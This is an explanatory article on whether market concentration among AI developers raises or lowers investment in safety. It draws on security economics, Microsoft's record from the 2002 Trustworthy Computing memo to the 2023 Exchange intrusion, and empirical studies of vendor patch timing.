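# Market concentration and investment in AI safety and reliability

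## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or users. Economists usually study its effect on prices. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may also affect safety effort, meaning the money, staff and computing power a developer commits, or the delay it accepts, to make a product less likely to cause harm. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have been watching them since 2023. People who have studied the question disagree about whether AI would be safer with fewer such companies or with more.

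Safety here concerns two kinds of failure. In everyday failures, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation or a coding tool deleting the wrong files, the user usually notices and suffers the harm. Large-scale failures, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control, could harm a great many people who never used the model. Customers can punish everyday failures by leaving but can do much less about large-scale ones, so market structure may well affect the two differently.

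Direct evidence on AI goes back only a few years, but economists and computer scientists who study software security have spent more than two decades examining why vendors ship flawed programs and how quickly they fix them.

### Two opposed claims

One claim is that competition erodes safety. Suppose two developers have models of nearly equal quality that need only three more months of testing before sale. A developer that waits loses three months of revenue, along with customers who sign up with the rival and stay out of habit. So each has a reason to trim the testing, whatever the other does. If both trim it, neither gains on the other, and the public gets two less-tested products. Even a developer that cares a great deal about safety may trim testing, reasoning that the market would otherwise go to someone who cares less. A firm without rivals loses little by waiting, and it has more to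 lose from an accident that frightens the public away from AI, because it has the whole market.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. It adds that a firm that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) go further in *Concentrating Intelligence*, arguing that if AI comes to pose serious dangers, society may have to sacrifice some of the consumer benefits of a competitive market.

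The opposing claim is that firms without rivals have little reason to improve. A company with competitors loses sales when its product fails. Without competitors, it can keep dissatisfied customers while putting off the repair, or write contracts that leave them with the loss, because nobody offers better terms. Its high profits do not help much, since they give it money to spend on safety but little reason to spend it. If most of the world relies on that company's system, which security researchers call a monoculture, a single flaw can affect all of those users at once.

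### Why a market may supply too little safety

Both claims assume a market that is already flawed. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that computer systems are insecure at least as much because of bad incentives as because of bad engineering. His later retrospective, *Security Economics*, notes that many people date the field of security economics from that paper. In 2006 Anderson and Moore reviewed the field's findings in *The Economics of Information Security*. Three of the explanations in that review are the most important.

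**Harm to third parties.** An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. Around 2000, attackers were taking over ordinary people's computers and using them to flood large websites with traffic. Anderson wrote that a user might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop that machine attacking Amazon or Microsoft. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared the owner of an insecure PC to someone burning a coal fire whose smoke the neighbours breathe. For AI, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that people use to make non-consensual intimate images. The people harmed are neither the developer nor its customers.

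**Hidden quality.** Buyers often cannot judge safety before they buy. Anderson and Moore explain the consequence with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Fifty good cars worth $2,000 each and fifty bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer would therefore offer about $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers likewise have no reason to trust a vendor's assurances about security, so they have no reason to pay extra for security. Often even the vendor does not know how secure its product is.

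AI makes the problem worse in at least one respect, because standard tests can miss differences in reliability. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen little difference between them.

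**Makers who do not pay for failures.** Anderson's best-known example is disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. Anderson and Moore observed in 2006 that software vendors had shifted most of the risk to others. The liability gap is the part of the harm that a maker does not have to pay for. Its size remains uncertain for AI. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders and users share responsibility for the result.

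None of this proves that firms always invest too little in safety. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025) treats misaligned incentives as central to security failures, but it also cites work in which one firm's strong defences divert attackers to less protected firms. Such a firm may spend more on its own protection than is best for everyone as a whole.

Anderson also explained why the rush to release can be so strong. In many information markets, a product gains value as more people adopt it, the first copy is expensive to produce while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. These features favour a single dominant firm, so entering early is very valuable. Anderson and Moore therefore call the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets. They add that platform vendors commonly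 neglect security while building their position and add too much of it later, to lock customers in. This complicates any simple comparison of few firms with many, because in their account firms skimp on safety while competing for dominance, and they compete fiercely because the winner will dominate a concentrated market.

A small calculation shows how the rival claims fit together. A developer weighing a safety test compares what the test costs with what it saves. Write *C* for the direct cost of the test and *D* for the profit lost by releasing later. Write *L* for the damages the test is expected to save the developer, and *R* for the profit it saves by keeping customers who would otherwise leave after a failure. The developer runs the test when

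*C* + *D* < *L* + *R*.

This condition includes harm to others only to the extent that courts and customers make the developer bear it. Rivals raise *D*, but they raise *R* only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. In an invented example, a test costs $10 million and prevents $60 million in expected harm. Delay costs $1 million without rivals and $8 million with them. Lost customers cost $15 million if rivals exist and buyers can judge safety, and $1 million otherwise.

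| Market | Cost of test plus delay | Saving if damages are $12m | Saving if damages are $4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | $11m | $13m: tests | $5m: skips |
| Rivals, buyers cannot judge safety | $18m | $13m: skips | $5m: skips |
| Rivals, buyers can judge safety | $18m | $27m: tests | $19m: tests |

If damages are $12 million, a firm that runs the test without rivals stops running it when rivals arrive, provided buyers can't judge the product's quality. If damages are $4 million, a firm without rivals skips the test, but competition leads it to run the test if buyers can judge quality. The test is worth running in every case because it prevents $60 million of harm. The disagreement is then about the relative size of *D* and *R*, which one can try to measure. For large-scale harm, *R* is probably small until such harm occurs, because buyers have no earlier failure to judge by.

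### Three meanings of "investment in safety"

Even with good measurements, people can misunderstand each other because "investment in safety" can refer to the whole industry's spending, the safety of each product, or the timing of release. A change in market structure can push these in opposite directions.

Suppose a lone developer spends $100 million on testing its model over nine months. A rival enters, and each firm now spends $60 million over four months. Industry spending has risen by 20%, but each product has had less testing, unless the firms share what they find. Users get both models five months sooner, which is a benefit if the models are sound. Someone could accurately describe this as either a rise or a fall in safety investment. A merger could do the reverse, reducing total spending by ending duplicated work while producing a better-tested product.

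Spending is a poor measure of safety. The American banks in Anderson's comparison spent less on security than the European banks but suffered less fraud, because they used the money more effectively.

The number of firms can also matter in itself. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. The city's safety depends on the laziest family in a siege, on the sum of everyone's efforts in a long war of attrition, and on the best fighter if champions settle the matter by single combat. In a model by the economist Hal Varian, adding participants makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable when the outcome depends on the weakest participant.

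AI plausibly involves all of these situations. Published safety research adds up across companies, or lets everyone use the best team's method. A catastrophe that any single developer could cause is more like the siege. If three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9%. With ten developers at 1% each, it rises to 9.6%, even though each developer's risk is half as large. Everyday chatbot failures are different because a bad product mostly hurts its own users.

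### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of all firms' squared market shares. It ranges from near 0 for a market with many small firms to 1 for a monopoly. A market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% has an HHI of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, compared with 0.25 if each firm has 25%. The unequal market scores higher because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Competition authorities often square the percentages themselves, so 0.30 becomes 3,000.

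The HHI depends on what is counted as a single seller. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2023 ChatGPT accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's products for 30%, and that both relied on OpenAI's models. Together they add 0.24 to the HHI if counted as two sellers, but 0.48 if counted as one source of models. The lower figure may be the relevant one for analyzing prices, while the higher one is relevant for analyzing the effects of a flaw in the underlying model.

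### The AI market in late 2026

Three developers lead the market for AI assistants: OpenAI with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini and Anthropic with Claude. In June 2026 the trade press reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority share, in Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) and Sunil's *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (2026). Sunil credited gains by Gemini and Claude. The Russian news site Monavista Daily published the underlying estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, with every other service below 5%. Those shares give an HHI of about 0.30 or 0.31, close to the textbook example above.

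A later estimate is very different. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives session shares for six chatbots in September 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. No rival to ChatGPT reached 10%, and the HHI comes to at least 0.66.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each firm counted. The shares Sensor Tower reports are consistent with its user numbers (1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini, 245 million for Claude), so a person who uses two assistants seems to count once for each. Graphite counted visits to websites and apps, which gives more weight to assistants that people open often. Neither estimate covers what businesses pay to build on the models. Either count supports calling the consumer market concentrated. It is harder to say how easily customers would leave after a safety failure, because many may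 already have a second assistant, but most visits still go to the first.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Meta and several Chinese companies have released models this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models. A leading developer that held a model back for a year of testing could therefore expect free models of about the same quality to be available by the time it released its own.

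Rising training costs push the other way, toward concentration. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if that continues. Korinek and Vipra explain that training is a huge fixed cost, while answering one more question is cheap, so the developer with the most users has the lowest training cost per user. The same model can also be used for medicine, programming and travel booking, which gives a further advantage to developers that serve many markets. As the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. If the market earns $5 billion before training costs and a competitive model costs $1 billion, there is room for five developers. If the cost triples while the market doubles, there is room for three. Korinek and Vipra did not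 claim to know whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

They see weaker network effects in AI than in social media, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. But they also describe a force toward concentration that older software markets lacked. A developer with better internal models can use them to build the next generation sooner, so its lead may keep growing. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a financial crash like those of the railroad era could also let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

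Forecasts about this market deserve some caution, as successive drafts by Korinek and Vipra (2024) show. In September 2023, they described a market in which GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. In April 2024, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, they expected concentration among the most capable models and intense competition behind them. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and the top models were so close that users comparing answers would prefer the best over the second-best only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

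Measured by users, the market is concentrated, but competition at the technical frontier has recently been close. This combination creates a problem for safety because a few systems reach most people while their makers still have reason to hurry. Bengio and colleagues warn about both concentration and competitive pressure, and note that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on whether these work in the long run. Increasing competition is not a simple solution either. Korinek and Vipra's remedies for concentration include sharing research results and releasing models openly, but they concede that both could become unsafe once models are dangerous enough.

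## Microsoft: how a dominant software vendor treated security

Microsoft once dominated personal computing far more than any company now dominates AI. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cites a market estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. That share alone puts the HHI at 0.88 or higher, compared with about 0.30 for AI assistants based on user numbers. Microsoft has kept most of the desktop market in the two decades since, and in that time it has sometimes spent heavily on security and sometimes neglected it.

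### Worms and the 2002 memo

In *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, Microsoft traces its change of course on security to three worms of 2000 and 2001, Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and Nimda could enter a Windows machine through any of five flaws. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours in December 2001 explaining such flaws to Bill Gates, then giving him a book on writing secure code.

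On 15 January 2002 Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, emailed every employee about Trustworthy Computing. When the company had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". His reasons were largely commercial, as the full text in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) shows. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a platform for web-based software, and he warned that people would not or could not use it unless they trusted it. He also worried that a flaw in one product lowered customers' opinion of the whole company. Microsoft's desktop customers were mostly captive, but it still had to win customers for .NET. Even a near-monopolist could therefore lose sales through poor security, mainly in markets it did not yet control.

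Many observers doubted Gates. The Register mocked him for boasting of a fix to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had made only after "years of grinding public humiliation." Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the new initiative as the company's third on security in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the company's top leadership.

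Microsoft's security initiative took time away from product development. USENIX's slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, citing the New York Times, records a plan for 7,000 programmers to stop development that February for security training, which is about 580 years of work if they all stopped for the whole month. In April, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) warned that the initiative might delay the next round of products. Microsoft later created the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of security checks built into its software development process, and in October 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* offers expert opinion rather than a measurement of the results, reporting that ten years after Gates's memo, security experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become harder to break into.

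### The argument of *CyberInsecurity*

In September 2003 Geer and six other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. They claimed that computers running the same system fail together and, separately, that a dominant vendor has weaker reasons to make its system secure.

A worm that can infect one Windows machine can infect nearly all of them, so it can spread widely without having to work on other systems. Backup machines protect against random faults but not against a flaw they all share. Geer and colleagues compared this monoculture to a farming region that plants a single crop and loses all of it to one blight.

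Geer and colleagues base their argument about incentives on lock-in. Microsoft tied Windows, Office and its web browser together through complex, undocumented connections, which made it hard for a rival to replace any one of them. Customers stayed because the people they exchanged documents with used Office. Within days, even a poor new Microsoft product therefore had too many users to dislodge. Geer and colleagues also argued that this integration bloated the code. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems were four to six times as large as competitors', assumed that complexity grows with the square of size, and inferred 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The estimate depends on this rule of thumb, because they did not count actual flaws.

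Geer and colleagues also reported that Microsoft had recently become willing to delay products for security reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the incentive claim. They took this as proof of monopoly power, since Microsoft alone no longer needed to ship on time. They may well be right, but the case for concentration relies on that same freedom to delay.

Shared failure can be a problem even when the dominant vendor is the more careful one. Suppose 100 hospitals all use one vendor's system, which has a 6% chance each year of a flaw that stops every machine running it. If two less careful vendors each supplied 50 hospitals instead, each would have an independent 10% yearly chance of such a flaw. Losing all 100 hospitals would cost $10 billion.

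| | One careful vendor | Two less careful vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 100 hospitals stop | 6% | 1% |
| Chance that exactly 50 stop | 0% | 18% |
| Average number stopped per year | 6 | 10 |
| Expected loss if 50 stopping costs $5bn | $0.6bn | $1.0bn |
| Expected loss if 50 stopping costs $1bn | $0.6bn | $0.28bn |

With the careful monopolist, fewer hospitals stop on average, but all of them stopping at once is six times as likely. Two vendors are better if the damage grows much faster than the number of hospitals that stop, for instance because working hospitals can take in patients from the others. If the damage is proportional to that number, the single vendor is better. Having two vendors also helps less if both build on a common component, since one flaw could then stop every hospital.

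Geer and colleagues wanted no operating system to run on more than 50% of the machines in any government or critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and make Office available on other systems. They saw little value in splitting the company into an operating-system firm and an applications firm, because that would just create two monopolies.

### Replies to the report

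Some of the argument that followed was about who was behind the report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, published it but said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The day after publication, Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake (Computerworld, *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics*, 2003). The firm had close ties to Microsoft (Weisman, *@stake Uproots Geer's Career After Anti-Microsoft Report*, 2003). Its stated reason, according to the digital rights group EDRi, was that Geer had released the report without its approval. Both sides had something to gain, which is a reason to check the report's argument but doesn't refute it.

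A more serious objection is that diversity creates extra work. An organisation with two operating systems has to train staff on both, test its programs on both and install two streams of patches. Geer and colleagues themselves complained that Microsoft alone had issued 39 patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days, and that few users could keep up. A second system also gives a spy another way in. In the hospital example, the chance that at least one system has a serious flaw is 19% with two vendors and 6% with one. Buying from two vendors makes it less likely that everything stops at once, but it may make a particular file easier to steal.

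Kingslan (2003), in *RE*, a reply on two security mailing lists, argued that attackers concentrate on Windows because it has so many users who may not be qualified to run a computer. If so, a popular replacement would attract the same attackers.

More recent work makes this argument precise. Arce, in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, presents a game in which two vendors compete for users while attackers choose a target. Write *v* for the value a vendor has at stake, *c* for the cost of defending it and *t* for the fraction of attackers who target that vendor. A vendor that defends gets *v* − *c* whether or not the attackers come. One that does not defend gets *v* if they stay away and loses *v* if they come, which averages (1 − 2*t*)*v*. Defence pays when

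*t* > *c* / 2*v*.

With $50 million at stake and a defence that costs $20 million, a vendor should defend once more than 20% of attackers target it. Gaining users strengthens the reason to defend when the share of attackers is above that threshold and weakens it when the share is below.

The model does not show whether attackers follow market share. Arce relies on outside evidence that they do, and could find none to the contrary. In one of the studies Arce cites, Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore found that web-publishing systems with a larger market share faced a higher risk of compromise. Several of the others measure the size of the organisation under attack rather than the software vendor's market share. If attackers do follow market share, Windows would have suffered more attacks than its rivals even with equally good engineering, and a small rival's clean record would be weak evidence that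 its software was more secure.

Arce also concludes that competing vendors raise their security together. In his model, for each unit of defence a rival adds, a vendor must add (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*) / *ts* units to keep its users from switching, where *s* is its share of users and *t* its share of attackers. If users and attackers are evenly split, the vendor has to match its rival one for one. A vendor with 90% of users and half the attackers needs to add only a ninth as much. A dominant firm is therefore under little pressure to improve, and even that pressure depends on users being able to tell how well each system is defended.

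### WannaCry and the CrowdStrike outage

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced hospitals in England to turn patients away. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days earlier. Geer and colleagues noted that when the Slammer worm hit in January 2003, the patch for it was also already available, and was six months old. They explained that so many machines stay unpatched because ordinary users don't understand the problem and operators of critical systems are afraid to install a change that might break something.

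WannaCry is therefore good evidence of shared failure, but it does little to show that a dominant vendor leaves known flaws open. It doesn't clear Microsoft entirely, because the company ended free support for Windows XP in 2014 while still selling patches to some organisations, and it gave other XP users a free fix only once the attack was under way. A single worm also can't show how quickly a firm usually repairs its products, so economists compare patch times over many flaws.

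A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused the outage of 19 July 2024 without any attack. The update was for protective software that runs in the innermost layer of Windows, and the machines that received it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals still came to a halt because so many large organisations had bought the same product, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike's customers on Mac and Linux computers were not affected, as expected if the shared-failure claim is correct.

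This risk depended on CrowdStrike's share among organisations that other people rely on, so its share of all computers would have badly understated it. CrowdStrike also had many competitors, including Microsoft, but competition did not stop it from sending an untried update to everyone at once.

Pushing every patch out faster would reduce the risk from attacks like WannaCry, which hurt organisations that updated late, but increase the risk from faulty updates like CrowdStrike's, which hurt organisations that updated immediately. Even a sole vendor can limit both risks by sending each update to a small group of machines first and to the rest within hours or days.

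### The 2023 intrusion

An intrusion into Microsoft's own cloud services further supports the claim about weak incentives. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts.

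When a user signs in, Microsoft's system issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and they used it to sign their own passes. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the procedure led to a major outage. Because of a separate error, business accounts also accepted passes signed with the consumer key, so the hackers could use one stolen key to open essentially any mailbox on the service. By stopping the replacements, Microsoft avoided an everyday reliability problem but accepted a security risk that fell largely on its customers.

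The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company had drifted away from the principles of Gates's memo. Some of the conduct it described looks like what one would expect from a vendor with captive customers. Microsoft charged extra for the detailed logs that reveal who has opened a mailbox. The State Department had paid for them and used them to build its own alarm, which alerted it to the intrusion before Microsoft knew. The Commerce Department had not paid, so it could not look back at what the hackers had done. The Board noted, though, that other cloud companies also charged extra for such logs.

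Customers also had trouble judging how bad the failure was. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, but soon realised it had no evidence for a central part. It corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The Board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how the theft had happened.

The Board's survey of other cloud companies is the nearest thing to a comparison group. After attacks on Google and dozens of other firms in 2009, Google automated the replacement of keys where it could and began recording the passes it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. Amazon tied each signature to a single action. Oracle gave every customer separate keys, so a thief with one key can reach only one customer. A single vendor can thus reduce the danger of monoculture by dividing up its own system. The Board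 also found a drawback to variety inside Microsoft, where teams used several code libraries to check passes, which made consistent checks harder and the repair slower.

Microsoft did worse here than three companies that compete with it in cloud services, and that competition had not made it catch up in more than a decade. Its hold on office software may be the reason, since a customer that depends on Microsoft's email and Office cannot simply buy them from Amazon, but the Board did not investigate this. Another plausible explanation for Google's extra effort is that the 2009 attackers had broken into Google.

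### Microsoft's response and the outside checks

Microsoft had announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the Board's report, it acknowledged the need for "a new culture of engineering security", in a statement that TechTarget quoted. Its security chief, Charlie Bell, promised to put security ahead of all other product features, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Overhauls Cybersecurity Strategy After Scathing CSRB Report*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company also set up a security governance council and named 13 deputy security chiefs.

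Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the programme had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months. Microsoft called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. The commentary *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that description because Microsoft never halted work on its main products, as it had in 2002.

In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that sign-in methods resistant to password theft protected 99.97% of the company's own user and device pairs. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said that three of the programme's objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026) reports that company leaders say they are seeing results. They may be right, but these are Microsoft's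 assessments of itself, and most of them describe precautions taken rather than a fall in break-ins.

The Board could not go back and check because the Trump administration removed all of its members, as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) dates the removal to January 2025. A former member later wrote in Lawfare that the order establishing the Board remained in force but the administration had not yet appointed new members.

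ProPublica found that FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, had authorised a Microsoft product for sensitive government data despite years of concern about its security. Government reviewers had complained that Microsoft's documentation was too poor for them to assess the product with confidence. The authorisation came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice, according to an account quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* by Schneier (2026), who also co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*. FedRAMP also relies partly on outside assessors whom the companies under review hire and pay. The case shows that Microsoft could win a large, expert customer's approval without first satisfying that customer's own reviewers, though their verdict dates from late 2024 and can't show whether Microsoft has improved since.

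Microsoft's history doesn't show how the company would have treated security if it had faced more competition. It dominated the desktop both in 2002, when it pulled thousands of programmers off their work for security training, and in 2021, when it stopped replacing its keys, so market share alone cannot explain both decisions. Each of its big reforms followed a public embarrassment. With stronger rivals it might have acted sooner, or it might have had less money and less freedom to delay its products. Over those years, attackers also changed, and much of the software moved from customers' own machines to the cloud. Separating the effect of competition from these other factors would require observing many vendors dealing with the same flaw at the same time.

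## Flaws shared by several vendors: rivals and faster repairs

Software vendors often have to repair the same flaw at the same time because many of them use the same borrowed code or follow the same technical standard, and a mistake in either appears in all their products. The number of vendors affected varies from flaw to flaw. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, used this variation to estimate how other vendors influence patch time, the number of days between a vendor learning of a flaw and releasing a fix. Their data cover many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. They presented the paper at WEIS (2006), an annual workshop on the economics of information security, and published a revised version in 2010.

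### Two sources of pressure

The first source is attackers, who can compare a vendor's patched program with the old one, see what changed and look for the same mistake elsewhere. The patch discloses the flaw and so puts any vendor that has not yet fixed it in more danger. Arora and colleagues call this the disclosure threat. It can come from any company with the same flaw, including one in a different business.

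Customers are the second source of pressure to fix flaws quickly, but only when the vendors compete with each other. If two rivals sell similar products with the same flaw, customers can see which one fixed it first and may leave the slower one.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the effect of the disclosure threat from the effect of competition. Suppose a company that makes web servers takes 100 days to fix a flaw that affects only its own product, 80 days when a printer manufacturer has the same flaw, and 50 days when another web server maker has it. Nobody chooses between a web server and a printer, so the first 20 days saved must come from the disclosure threat. The other 30 come from customers comparing the two web servers.

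In the 2005 paper, the threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days and competition for customers by 52 days on average. The effect of competition is surprisingly large, given how poorly buyers generally judge security. They may judge repairs of a shared flaw better, because the flaw is the same and the release dates are public. In the earlier calculation, rivals raise *R*, the profit a firm saves by keeping its customers, when those customers have something simple to compare.

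The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), divides the effects differently. The direct effect comes from vendors in the same market that share the flaw, and the indirect effect from those in other markets. A rival's patch also alerts attackers, so the direct effect probably includes some of the disclosure threat. The study found support for both effects, but its abstract no longer gives them in days. The direction of the results is therefore safer to rely on than the earlier figures of 24 and 52 days.

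Larger vendors also released patches faster. In the 2005 paper, a 10% increase in a product's sales was associated with a patch arriving about 2.5 days earlier. This makes sense because a patch costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million, and a vendor with more customers has more to lose by leaving them exposed. Products may also sell well partly because their makers repair them quickly.

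If the pattern holds for larger differences, a vendor with twice the sales would release its patch about 18 days earlier. If two equal sellers merged and no other rival shared the flaw, the larger size would speed up the patch by about 18 days, but losing the rival would delay it by up to 52. This comparison of averages is rough, but it suggests that concentration has an advantage that partly offsets the loss of a rival, even in a study that concludes that competition improves quality.

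### Other reasons shared flaws get faster repairs

Flaws that affect many vendors may differ from flaws that affect one. If the flaw is in a shared component, the component's maintainers may write the repair for everyone, which leaves each vendor with less work. A widespread flaw also attracts more press coverage. Either difference could shorten patch times even if no vendor worried about its rivals.

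Both explanations would apply whether or not the other affected vendors are rivals, so they are a bigger problem for the 24-day estimate than for the 52-day one, which depends on the presence of companies selling similar products. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because vendors that share a flaw sometimes agree to publish their fixes on the same day. A company that finishes early then has to wait for the others, which makes its patch time longer than the time it took to prepare the fix.

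Arora and colleagues also concluded in 2005 that users lose less when more vendors share a flaw, to the extent that earlier patches reduce losses. That condition matters because a shared flaw usually exposes more people to begin with, and the first patch puts the slower vendors' customers at greater risk. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of 8.4 million computers over five years, looked at 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The two patches came out a median of 11 days apart, and 118 days apart in the worst case. Many computers ended up with only one of the two applications patched. Rivals may shorten everyone's patch time and still leave the slowest vendor's customers worse off than if nobody had revealed the flaw.

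### Disclosure without a rival

Someone other than a competitor can create the disclosure threat by publishing the flaw. Two of the same researchers, Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, studied this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security information service, with records from CERT, a coordination centre that receives reports of flaws, alerts the vendors and later publishes the details.

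They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day and disclosure raises it to 2.5%, the average wait falls from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and patched more slowly when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw. Open-source vendors, which publish their program code, were faster than closed-source ones. The researchers reported consistent results from a second, publicly available data set.

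If this is right, an outside body can reproduce part of the effect of competition in a market with only one vendor, but not the larger part, because a captive customer who learns of a slow repair still can't switch to another vendor. Laws may help with that. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure. It also found that they were quicker to fix flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that let attackers stop a system from working.

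Later authors have largely accepted that disclosure speeds up repairs. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a study of programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, says the 2010 result is consistent with the idea that disclosure makes delay costly for vendors. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of how organisations manage patches, emphasises the role of bodies such as CERT in getting vendors to act.

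A public reanalysis casts some doubt on the result. The blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) uses data released by Arora and colleagues. It describes the data as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003, so this may be their second data set rather than their main one. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to fix publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The blogger suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first.

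The blogger then fitted a model that allowed for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. They concluded that patches took about 35% longer on average when the report was private. The difference was around 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. In a revised model, the average difference was 63%.

However, the blogger seems to have read the first model backwards. It estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means a faster repair. Severity and open-source code both have positive coefficients, as expected if vendors fix severe flaws and open-source products sooner. Private reporting has a positive coefficient too. For a flaw of average severity, the post's combined coefficients imply that patches for privately reported flaws arrived at 2.8 times the rate of those for public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Disclosure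 was therefore associated with faster repairs only in 2003.

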